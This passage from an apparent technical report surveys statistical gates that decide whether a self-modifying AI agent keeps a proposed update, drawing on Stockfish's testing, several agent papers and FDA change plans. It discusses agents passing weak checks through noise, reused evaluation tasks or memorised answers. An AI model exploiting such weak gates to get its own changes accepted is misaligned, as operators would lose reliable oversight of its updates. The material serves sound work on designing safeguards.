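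Measuring the average lead so far doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent leads its control by 8 points for the first 3,000 tasks, then trails it by 2 points after a redesign. Its average lead is still 3 points at 6,000 tasks and doesn't fall to zero until 15,000. The operator would be using the worse version for 12,000 tasks while the average lead remained positive, and an interval around that average could be correct the whole time.

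Even estimating a policy's average value so far requires a method that allows the value to change. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated an abrupt change at step 1,000. A betting-based confidence sequence designed for a constant value was tight before the change, but afterward it failed to contain the running average. Their sequences for a changing value allow any pattern of change, but assume that the agent's actions don't affect later tasks or rewards. If the actions do affect them, as when a ride-hailing agent moves drivers, the intervals still cover a well-defined quantity, but not the value the policy would have had if it had been used from the start.

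To learn about the recent past, the operator has to discard or separate older data. Subtracting an earlier running average from the current one is possible in principle, but it magnifies the errors in both. In the table's example, using this method on a sequence of 10,000 tasks would give the average lead over the last 2,000 to within ±29 points, which is useless. Starting a new sequence for those 2,000 tasks gives ±6.8 points. If the operator starts a new sequence each month for a year and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them fails, each gets an error rate of 5%/12, and the margin widens to ±8.6 points. A shorter window is more up to date but gives a less precise estimate.

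Each instant brings at most one task, so a window can only measure the average lead over a period. Estimating the current lead requires an assumption about how fast the lead can change. If the operator is confident that it moves by no more than 1 point during the window, the current lead is within 1 point of the window's average, and widening the interval by 1 point at each end covers it. This assumption fails after a regime change, so a known event such as a redesign is a good reason to start a new window.

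### Fishtest

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has used sequential tests at a large scale for years. When its developers propose a small change, volunteers' computers play games between the changed version and the current one. Fishtest, the system that organises the games, could draw on tens of thousands of processor cores by 2023, according to Stockfish.

Each worker reports its results every eight games, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, so a long test produces tens of thousands of reports. Running an ordinary 5% test after each report would raise a false alarm more than half the time. Fishtest instead uses a generalised form of Wald's test. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this test replaces the unknown quantities in the two hypotheses, such as the rate of draws, with the values that best fit the data, and it behaves like Wald's test when the error rates are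 small.

Fishtest also scores games in pairs, with the two engines playing the same opening with the colours reversed. This removes much of the luck of the opening, as testing agents on the same tasks removes much of the luck of which tasks they get. Fishtest's hypotheses use *normalised Elo*, a rating difference measured relative to how much results vary from game to game. The expected length of a test then depends only on the hypotheses, not on how often games end in a draw. At the short time limit, a gain of 2 points in normalised Elo means scoring about 50.15% instead of 50%.

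Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the usual procedure. A change first has to pass a test with short games, in which each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it goes on to longer games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move. Changes that simplify the code get an easier test, because simpler code is worth having even without a gain in strength. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the current pairs of hypotheses:

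| Test | Null | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| New feature, short games | 0 | 2 |
| New feature, long games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simplification, either length | −1.75 | 0.25 |

The thresholds are ±2.94, which correspond to 5% error rates. Assuming a change has the same effect in short and long games, Wald's formulas imply that it passes both tests about 0.06% of the time if it is useless, 9% if it adds 1 point, and 77% if it adds 2 points. The system therefore avoids bad changes partly by rejecting many small improvements.

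Testing a single change to the chess engine Stockfish can take more than 150,000 games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), from a website that tests each new version of Stockfish, reprints the developers' notes on a small change to the search. The change passed after 89,472 short games (23,291 wins and 22,895 losses) and 95,880 long ones. A simplification described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) took 41,504 short games and 111,234 long ones.

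A test takes longest when the change's true effect lies between the two hypotheses. A speed improvement listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) needed 480,448 short games. The test was designed to separate a gain of 0 points from a gain of 2, and the measured gain was about 1.4. Tests of weaker engines need fewer games, because their developers can still find large gains. The wiki suggests hypotheses of 0 and 10 for engines outside the top 200. The number of games falls with the square of the gap between the hypotheses, so such a test takes about a twenty-fifth as many games as Stockfish's.

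Some effects depend on the length of the game. One change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) passed after 134,144 short games but failed after 75,360 long ones. The developers adopted it anyway and reported that it found more forced checkmates in a separate set of positions. Another change, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), passed two tests with very long games but measured 1.5 ± 1.5 Elo worse in short ones. A sequential test limits errors due to chance only for the conditions in which the games are played.

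Stockfish's rules forbid contributors from stopping a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug early. They also limit developers to four or five attempts at the same idea, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Wald's thresholds cover only the final decision, so the score in an unfinished test has no guarantee. A confidence sequence would let developers interpret the score at any point, but with wider intervals.

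### Measuring the total gain

A passed test shows that a change probably helps, but it gives a poor estimate of how much. In the example comparing win rates of 50% and 60% among disagreements, a test that accepts the new version after only 50 disagreements must have recorded about 35 wins, or 70%. Early successes are usually due partly to luck, so the gains measured in these tests are too high on average. The FAQ warns that developers who add up the measured gains of all accepted changes will overestimate the engine's progress.

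To measure total progress, the Stockfish project plays the current version against an earlier release, which serves as a frozen control. The project reports that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A gain of 44 Elo corresponds to scoring about 56% of the points.

Even these comparisons have errors that more games don't remove. Changes survive partly because they do well from the openings used in testing, so the gain may shrink with different openings. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, which some processors run much faster than others. Older releases did not use one, so the measured gain over them depends on which volunteers' computers are connected during the test. The difference between two successive measurements against the same release also has an error of 2 to 3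 Elo, so a disappointing result may mean only that the previous one was too high by chance.

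## How should each proposed update be accepted or rejected?

A self-modifying agent repeatedly decides whether to keep a change to itself, often with nobody checking the decision. In each round, a *proposer*, usually a language model, suggests a change to the agent's prompt, notes or code. The current version (the incumbent) and the changed version (the candidate) then attempt a set of evaluation tasks. A rule called the *gate* determines from their scores whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The next round starts from whichever version was kept, usually with the same evaluation tasks.

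### Keeping whatever raises the score

The most common gate is *greedy acceptance*, which keeps a candidate if it scores higher. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe an agent that writes programs. In round 17, the proposer suggested telling the agent to check its program against the first supplied example before finishing. On 40 evaluation problems, the candidate did better on four, worse on two and the same on 34. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate accepted the change, which then lowered the score on held-out problems. If the candidate had been equally likely to do better or worse on each of the six problems where the scores differed, it would have done better on at least four of them 34% of the time.

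A useless change passes this gate easily. Suppose the candidate and incumbent disagree on 10% of 40 tasks, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The candidate then scores higher about 40% of the time. If the noise were new in every round, a loop that tried 30 useless changes would accept about 12 of them. Greedy acceptance is in effect a series of significance tests with a 40% false positive rate and no correction for the number of tests.

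Reusing the tasks can also make useless changes look like improvements. If the proposer offers 20 such changes to the same incumbent, the best will appear to gain about 9 points on those 40 tasks, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Later candidates can adapt to peculiarities of the same tasks as well. A larger evaluation set reduces the noise, but the number of comparisons still grows.

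ZayxShawn measured the effect in the experiments on PACE, the gate that uses a betting test. The agents were small Qwen2.5 language models with fixed weights, and in each round a second model proposed one change to their instructions. The gate tested each change on the same 40 school mathematics problems. ZayxShawn then checked the accepted changes on 120 other problems and called an acceptance false if the score on these problems had not risen.

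In the controlled setting, the instructions initially contained a harmful sentence, so one large improvement was available. The greedy gate accepted 3 to 3.4 changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. In the other setting, no large improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied randomly, as they do in ordinary use. There the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy over the run, while the largest lost nothing. The percentages are approximate because a score on 120 problems is also noisy.

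### Testing each candidate separately

PACE starts a new bet for each candidate and accepts the candidate only if the bet's wealth reaches 20. In the controlled setting, it accepted the one real improvement in every run and nothing else. For the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained 54 on average, and its results varied widely between runs. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. When no large improvement was available, it accepted at most 0.3 changes per run on average.

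The results support testing in general more than betting in particular. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks matched PACE in the controlled setting and, like PACE, accepted fewer than one change per run in the other setting.

The controlled setting was also easy for a strict gate, because removing the harmful sentence raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points. With PACE's stake of half the wealth, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses for the wealth to reach 20. On 40 tasks, each used once, it must therefore score at least 20 points higher than the incumbent. When ZayxShawn used a milder sentence, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and the greedy gate gained 18, although 17% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false. If a mature agent's updates add a point or two each, PACE with 40 tasks would reject almost all of them.

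PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each candidate, so 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The limit can fail if the proposer learns from results on the evaluation tasks, because it can produce a candidate that wins on those tasks but is no better on others. ZayxShawn offers experiments but no theorem for that case.

An average score can also hide damage to tasks that the agent already solves. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a broken task more weight than a repaired one. If a broken task counts double, a candidate has to win significantly more than two-thirds of the tasks on which its result differs from the current agent's. At the 5% level, eight wins and no losses would pass, but nine wins and one loss would not. SAGE also caps the share of solved tasks that a change may break. In tests with five benchmarks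 and four language models, it broke a smaller share of solved tasks than greedy acceptance in 19 of 20 settings and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on a benchmark of office work, the share fell from 42.8% to zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers one comparison at a time and does not control the error over a whole run that reuses the same tasks.

### An error budget for the whole run

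A *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the *familywise error rate*, the probability of wrongly accepting at least one change in the whole run.

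The operator chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and gives the kth test an error level αₖ so that the levels add up to at most δ. The chance of a false acceptance at test k is at most αₖ, so the chance of any false acceptance during the run is at most the sum of the levels, and therefore at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, and each candidate can depend on everything that happened before it. But each test must be valid given that history, and the operator must fix its level before seeing its data.

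One schedule that works for a run of any length is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

If the kth test has level δ/[k(k + 1)], the levels add up to δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Failed tests also use up part of δ, and restarting the program must not reset k.

Stricter levels require more data. For a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the differences between scores are bounded, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of paired tasks is enough:

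n = (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

Here μ is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. For a 5-point gain and 80% power, 2/μ² is 800. At a level of 5%, the term in square brackets is 1.73 + 1.27 = 3.00, which gives about 7,200 pairs. At the tenth attempt, the term is 2.77 + 1.27 = 4.04, which gives about 13,100 pairs. The table compares these sample sizes with those for a one-sided McNemar's test, assuming that the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks.

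| Test | Error level | Pairs, Hoeffding | Pairs, McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 5% | 7,200 | 240 |
| 1st attempt | 2.5% | 8,100 | 310 |
| 10th attempt | 0.045% | 13,100 | 670 |
| 100th attempt | 0.0005% | 18,200 | 1,100 |

The choice of test affects the number of paired comparisons needed much more than the error budget does. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the versions disagreeing on every task, so it is extremely conservative when they rarely disagree. Dividing the error budget among more attempts adds fairly few comparisons, because the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

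That holds only if the operator can keep adding tasks. Wu and colleagues considered tests limited to 512 comparisons each and a candidate whose true win rate is 55%. Their betting test accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. With that much data, no test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time at the stricter level. They also proved that if the evidence per attempt is capped like this, the agent will almost surely stop accepting updates at some point, although their bound is too loose to predict when.

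In one of their simulations, which had 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, an agent adjusted the settings of a program for numerical integration. A gate that accepted any candidate that looked better on eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The gate with an error budget made none, and its final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. A gate that tested every candidate at the 5% level, without a budget across the run, also made no false acceptances and used fewer evaluations. The 76.5% figure therefore supports testing candidates, but not specifically using a budget. With a stricter definition of success, even the eight-task gate made no false acceptances.

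The second simulation mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates. The budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to about 0.2%, and nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. It also made the agent miss real improvements. When the largest available gains were small, the agent with the budget accepted 0.32 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the agent that tested each candidate at 5%.

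### Limiting the share of bad updates

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, allows some bad updates but limits the *false evolution rate*, which is the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent worse by at least a chosen margin. This rate adapts the false discovery rate from statistics to a sequence of decisions. With the settings used in the experiments, TRUST guarantees that on average no more than 30% of accepted updates make the agent worse by 10 points or more.

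TRUST divides the 30% across rounds. Over 30 rounds, it allocates 1 percentage point to each by default, and the error level for a round is that allocation multiplied by one plus the number of updates accepted so far. The first candidate is tested at 1% and needs a wealth of 100. After four acceptances, the level is 5% and a wealth of 20 is enough. The level can rise because a bad update that follows R earlier acceptances can make up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final total. Its expected contribution to the share of bad updates is therefore at most the level divided by R + 1, which is the round's allocation, and the allocations add up to no more than 30%. A language model can raise or lower the allocation for a candidate depending on how promising it looks, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is poor.

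Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks with two language models, running each of the six combinations five times for 30 rounds. In each round, the gate could use up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. The researchers then measured each version on 300 separate tasks. The table averages the six combinations, and its last column gives the largest drop from an earlier peak.

| Gate | Final gain | Accepted updates that didn't help | Largest fall |
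|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 2.8 points | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 0.05 points |

The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% is much better than the guarantee required, since the measure counts every update that failed to help, however small the loss. PACE did slightly better on this measure, though the reported standard errors imply a difference of only one run, with a bad acceptance in one of PACE's 30 runs and two of TRUST's. TRUST gained 2.4 points more than PACE, probably in part because it tolerates a small loss, so a candidate with no effect is already 10 points above the level that TRUST tests against.

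Greedy acceptance ended only 1.2 points behind TRUST, even though nearly half of its acceptances didn't help. Gao and colleagues had planted weaknesses in the initial agent, so large gains were available early under every gate. Greedy acceptance captured them quickly but lost some of them in later rounds.

The poor result for the Statistical Gödel Machine reflects the small sample more than the use of error budgets. Gao and colleagues tested candidates on 40 tasks. At the levels they used, a Hoeffding test requires a candidate to score about 32 points higher to be accepted at the first attempt, and 47 points higher at the tenth, even with a generous total error budget of 50%. The gate accepted three updates in 30 runs.

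### Reusing the evaluation tasks

All these guarantees depend on tests that remain valid when the loop has used the tasks before. According to Wu and colleagues, reuse is safe if the operator freezes the candidate and then draws tasks at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. The new draw provides the randomness that the test needs, even if earlier candidates attempted the same tasks. But the guarantee then covers only the average score on the pool, so an agent that memorised the pool's answers would correctly pass even if it were no better at anything else.

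TRUST is meant to guarantee performance on new tasks, so it needs an assumption about how much reusing tasks inflates a candidate's score. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues assume that an unacceptable candidate appears at most 2 points better than the permitted loss on tasks the loop has already used. They don't derive this figure from data, but some arithmetic on their procedure can suggest whether it is reasonable.

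At 40 tasks per round from a pool of 200, the loop has used 36% of the pool after two rounds and 89% after ten. There are at least two ways for a candidate to benefit:

- **Screening.** In each round the proposer writes three candidates, and the loop picks the one that scores best on 20 of the previous round's tasks. If all three are equally bad and each disagrees with the incumbent on 20% of tasks, the winner looks about 8 points better than it is on those 20. In the second round, they are half of the 40 tasks used so far, so the average benefit on used tasks is about 4 points. After ten rounds it is less than 1 point.
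- **Memory.** One permitted change adds up to three past cases to the agent's memory. If these come from the evaluation pool and include the answers, the candidate could gain three tasks. That is 7.5 points on 40 used tasks, but only 1.7 points on the 179 used after ten rounds.

The 2-point allowance therefore looks too small in the early rounds and about right later. The resulting error is limited because only a fifth of the tasks drawn in the second round have been used before. Even if both effects were at their largest, the candidate would look about 2 points too good over the whole sample after the correction, and the guarantee would cover losses of 12 points or more instead of 10.

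Gao and colleagues also varied the allowance on one benchmark. The share of accepted updates that didn't help was 23.3% with no correction, 10% with a 2-point allowance and 0% with a 6-point allowance. These results are consistent with reuse inflating candidates' measured gains, but a larger allowance makes the gate stricter whatever caused the bad acceptances. Comparing candidates' gains on used and unused tasks would test directly whether reuse inflates them.

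Scores from earlier rounds can also reduce the number of evaluations a later test needs, without counting as evidence in that test. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers loops that propose several candidates at once and keep at most one. Its method, BranchCert, reads the scores in a random task order and compares every candidate with the same incumbent scores. It stops once it finds a candidate that is good enough or shows that none is. Before the round begins, it predicts the results from the scores of earlier rounds, and it then bets only on the errors in those predictions. Bad predictions increase the number of evaluations needed but don't raise the error rate.

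Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested BranchCert on six recorded runs in which the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions. BranchCert needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions, while a method that assumed the worst possible value for every unread score needed 39.9%. A gate modelled on a practical prompt optimiser judged candidates on three tasks and a small control set, and in 57.8% of replays it accepted a candidate that didn't meet the requirements. BranchCert's 5% error budget covers all its rounds together. As with Wu and colleagues' pool, its guarantee applies to a fixed set of tasks.

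### When an update changes its own test

An update may also change the tasks that the agent later receives, as in the ride-hailing example. Because of this effect, called *performativity*, a candidate that wins under today's conditions might not win under the conditions it creates. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, subtracts an allowance for it from the lower end of the confidence interval for the gain:

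corrected bound = lower bound − ε × W₁

W₁ measures how far apart the candidate's and incumbent's scores are, and ε measures how strongly the environment responds to a change in the agent. If the lower bound on the refund agent's gain is 3 points, the scores are 8 points apart and ε is 0.25, the correction is 0.25 × 8 = 2 points and the corrected bound is 1 point. When every score is a success or a failure, W₁ is the difference in success rates, so a candidate with a larger gain gets a larger correction.

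The operator has to know an upper limit for ε, which is hard to estimate before the update is in use. Sengupta says the whole procedure has not been proven safe when the agent writes its own candidates, and left this gate out of the live programming experiments because it took too long to run.

### Which error should a gate control?

Researchers disagree about which kind of error a gate should limit. ZayxShawn limits the error for each decision, and found that a correction for the number of tests was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Wu and colleagues limit the chance of any error in the run, because an accepted update changes everything the agent does next, and restoring the old version doesn't recover the resources used after a bad update. Gao and colleagues limit the share of errors, because they consider limiting the chance of any error too restrictive when evaluation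 tasks are scarce.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on how harmful a bad update is. An agent tests 200 candidates on 1,500 tasks each. Twenty add 1 point, the other 180 add nothing, and each candidate changes the outcome on 2% of tasks. The middle row assumes the gate's error level is already set so that a tenth of its acceptances are false.

| What the gate limits | Error level per test | Real improvements accepted | Useless changes accepted |
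|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision, at 5% | 5% | 17 of 20 | 9 of 180 |
| Share of errors, at 10% | 0.75% | 12 of 20 | 1.4 of 180 |
| Any error in the run, at 5% | 0.025% | 5 of 20 | 0.05 of 180 |

If useless changes are harmless, testing each decision at 5% is best because it brings the most improvement. But a change that adds nothing on the evaluation tasks may do damage they don't measure, such as making the agent slower or ruder to customers. In this example, limiting the share of errors becomes better once each useless change does more than about 0.6 points of damage, and limiting the chance of any error becomes best above about 6 points.

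A limit on the error rate per decision therefore suits an agent that tries few candidates, or one whose operator can easily detect and undo a bad update. A limit on the chance of any error suits an agent that handles payments or medical decisions, where one bad update could do lasting harm, and whose operator can run thousands of evaluation tasks. A limit on the expected share of accepted updates that are bad suits a long run with many real improvements. It gives little assurance in a short run because it applies to the average over many runs. If an agent accepts two updates and one is bad, half of its accepted updates are bad, even if the average is within the limit.

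None of the three limits how much damage a single false acceptance can do. A gate that tolerates small losses, as TRUST does, can also approve a series of them, which is the problem medical regulators have studied longest.

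## Can a series of approved updates leave the agent worse?

A gate that allows small losses can let the agent become much worse over a series of updates, even if it applies its rule correctly each time. Suppose the refund agent completes 60% of requests, and its gate accepts any update that is less than 2 points worse than the version in use. Ten updates that each lose just under 2 points would bring the agent down to about 40%.

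Some drugs are approved through a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a margin agreed in advance. A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable if the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects. But if each new drug is compared only with the most recently approved one, the small losses can add up, which medical statisticians call *bio-creep*. Operators of software agents may also allow a margin, since an update may cut costs or simplify the code. Stockfish's easier test for simplifications allows such a margin.

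Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because a larger test is more likely to approve a candidate whose loss is real but smaller than the margin. Suppose a candidate is truly 1 point worse than the current version, the two disagree on 10% of tasks, and the gate uses a 2-point margin and a 5% error level. The candidate passes 26% of the time with 1,000 shared tasks, 64% with 4,000 and 94% with 10,000.

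### Which earlier versions to compare with

Comparing each candidate with the original version limits the total loss, but the agent can still lose everything it has gained since. The table applies a 2-point margin to three hypothetical candidates, ignoring noise.

| | Original | Best so far | Current | Candidate | Passes against current? | Passes against original? | Passes against every approved version? |
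|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline from the start | 60% | 60% | 55% | 54% | yes | no | no |
| Sudden loss of earlier gains | 60% | 75% | 75% | 59% | no | yes | no |
| Slow loss of earlier gains | 60% | 75% | 66% | 65% | yes | yes | no |

In the last row, the agent has lost 9 of the 15 points it had gained, but the candidate still passes both tests. Comparing the candidate with every approved version, or at least with the best of them, would catch the decline.

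### Approval policies for medical software

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They judged each version by its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than a set margin (5 points in their simulations).

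Feng and colleagues considered two simple policies, both of which test each candidate at the 5% level. "Baseline" compares the candidate with the version first approved, and "Reset" compares it with the version approved most recently. Neither policy limits the errors that build up over many updates, so they defined error rates that can be used to limit them.

The *bad approval count* is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent time window. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved before it, so a series of small losses counts as an error once the total exceeds the margin.

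The *bad approval ratio* suits a manufacturer that can tolerate occasional mistakes if the software improves overall. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new *benchmarks*. A benchmark is an approved version that has also passed a test of superiority, with no margin, over the previous benchmark. A matching *bad benchmark ratio* is used to limit how often a version becomes a benchmark without being better than the previous one. The ratios count benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could add approvals by switching between two equally good versions. TRUST, the gate for language-model agents that raises its error level after each accepted update, may have this problem because it also accepts updates that add nothing.

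To control the bad approval count, their policy works as follows:

1. The developer proposes a version, which then stays fixed, and the policy assigns it an error level.
2. A group-sequential test evaluates it on patient data collected after the proposal, for a limited number of periods.
3. The test compares it with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison it fails.
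4. The policy approves the version only if it passes every comparison.

Because a candidate must pass every comparison, each one can use the full error level. A bad candidate is approved only if it wrongly passes every comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error level. Comparing a candidate with twenty earlier versions therefore carries no more risk of a bad approval than comparing it with one, although a good candidate has more chances to fail.

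The error levels of all tests due to end within the window must total no more than a fixed budget. Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 periods. With one proposal per period and an even split, each test gets a level of about 1.3%. The policy recovers a test's share of the budget once the test leaves the window. Otherwise, the budget would eventually run out and the software could no longer change. But bad approvals can then continue indefinitely, at a rate of up to about one every 75 periods. The policy that controls the ratios works similarly but gains extra budget from each new benchmark.

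Feng and colleagues simulated each situation 50 times. In the first, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second, proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives specificity; the results for sensitivity were similar.

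| Policy | Declining proposals, final version | Rising and falling proposals, average over time | Improving proposals, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Reset (latest version only) | 71.9% | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Baseline (original only) | 77.8% | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| Bad approval count | 78.1% | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| Ratios | 78.2% | 78.6% | 75.7% |

When proposals declined, Reset approved about nine updates and lost almost 7 points, more than the 5-point margin. The two controlled policies approved about one update on average and lost less than a point. When proposals rose and fell, Baseline approved about 42 updates. Many of these were bad, but Baseline approved them because versions that had lost most of their gains were still better than the original.

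Reset did slightly better than the controlled policies when proposals rose and fell, and both simple policies did better when every proposal was good. The controlled policies were slower to approve good updates, which lowered their average specificity by 1 to 3 points in the third situation. An operator whose proposals are mostly good accepts this loss in exchange for protection it may rarely need.

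These guarantees assume that the patient population doesn't change. In a further simulation, the versions' performance rose and fell over time. When the ranking of the versions stayed the same, the policy that limits the bad approval count made about as few errors as in a constant population. When the ranking kept changing, it approved versions that were better only temporarily, and specificity ended at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for software that never changed. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that rankings are reasonably stable before using their policies. They also suggest that human experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle updates in between.

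### Declining to answer when conditions change

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows the patient population to change, even in response to the software, but assumes a limit on how fast. Each version has an average loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The paper assumes that no version's loss on current patients exceeds its average over the last few periods by more than a known amount V.

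The software can also decline to make a prediction, which carries a fixed penalty δ. In a hospital, a doctor might examine the patient instead, and the refund agent could pass a request to an employee.

Feng's method, learning to approve, combines several approval strategies. They differ in how readily they approve new versions, how much they rely on past performance to predict future performance, and how quickly they respond to recent losses. One of them always declines to predict. The others exclude any version whose loss, allowing for estimation error, might be much greater than δ. After each period, the method updates every strategy's weight:

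new weight = old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate λ controls how fast the weights change. With λ = 1.6, about the average value in Feng's simulations, two strategies that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in each period would have weights of 58% and 42% after one period, and 83% and 17% after five.

This limits the average loss because the strategy that always declines never loses more than δ. Suppose m strategies start with weight 1/m each, and ignore the rescaling. After T periods, the declining strategy still has weight exp(−λδT)/m, so the total weight is at least that much. But each period in which the combined software has loss L multiplies the total weight by at most 1 − (1 − e^−λ)L. Large losses would push the total below the weight of the declining strategy, which is impossible. It follows that

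average loss ≤ [λδ + (ln m)/T] / (1 − e^−λ)

With ten strategies, 50 periods and δ = 0.15, this bound is lowest at λ = 0.7, where it equals 0.30. Feng tightens it by using the limit on drift, which caps how much any approved version is likely to lose in a period. The tighter bound allows a learning rate nearly three times as high at the same value of 0.30, so the method can approve good updates faster.

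The operator chooses a margin ε and sets λ so that the average loss is at most δ + ε. In the simulations, ε was 0.6δ, so this bound was 60% above the loss from never making a prediction. It limits the harm from bad updates, but software that never made a prediction would also satisfy it, so only experiments can show whether the method benefits from good updates.

Feng ran four simulations of 50 periods, each with 75 new labelled cases per period. The population changed in two of them and stayed constant in the other two, one with good proposals and one with unreliable proposals. The best fixed strategy varied by simulation. Repeated significance tests worked well in constant populations but badly when the population shifted after each approval. A strategy designed for hostile conditions handled those shifts well but did badly in constant populations. The version of Feng's method that combined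 twelve strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four simulations.

Feng also tested the method on real data. In one test, a simulated developer retrained a model every three months to predict deaths in hospital, using data from over 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2009 and 2019. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while learning to approve had an average loss of about 0.08. Approving every update without testing did best, at 0.075. In the other test, which predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews, repeated significance tests did best and learning to approve did almost as well.

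In both datasets, the method came close to the best simple strategy without knowing in advance which one it was. Neither dataset tests its protection severely, because retraining worked well in both and the hospital data had randomly shifted dates, which hides some of the drift. The guarantee depends on a correct value for V, and a regime change could exceed any limit based on past drift. The method also needs a correct label for every monitored case, which may be hard to get when the software influences treatment.

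### What the FDA asks manufacturers to test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get a series of updates approved in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can submit, along with its device, a plan that describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance isn't binding, though parts of it describe legal requirements.

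The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. It says the manufacturer should set the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and keep the test data separate from the training data. If a modification fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it should record the failure and not release the modification. The plan should also assess the cumulative effect of all the modifications, and FDA slides on the 2025 edition repeat this recommendation.

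Testing against two versions prevents both a slow decline from the original and a sudden loss of recent gains. It can miss a slow loss of earlier gains, as the last row of the table of hypothetical candidates shows. A manufacturer could catch this loss by also testing against the best version so far. The guidance leaves margins and error rates to the manufacturer's plan, so the protection also depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the FDA accepts.

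A chain of comparisons can also form between products. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the *predicate*. If the predicate has changed under an authorised plan, the law requires a comparison with the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This prevents updates that the FDA has not reviewed individually from lowering the standard for the next product. But once the FDA clears a later application that includes the changes, the modified device can serve as a predicate, so some creep remains possible across successive clearances.

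### Updates that outgrow the data

A series of updates can also make an agent too flexible for the amount of data it has, even if every update raises its score. Suppose the refund agent predicts fraud from order size, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 allows one cut-off between "fraud" and "not fraud", and each further degree allows one more. At degree 19, the agent can reproduce any pattern of answers in 20 past cases with different order sizes. Even if coin tosses had determined those answers, it could score 100% on the past cases, but it would do no better than chance on new ones.

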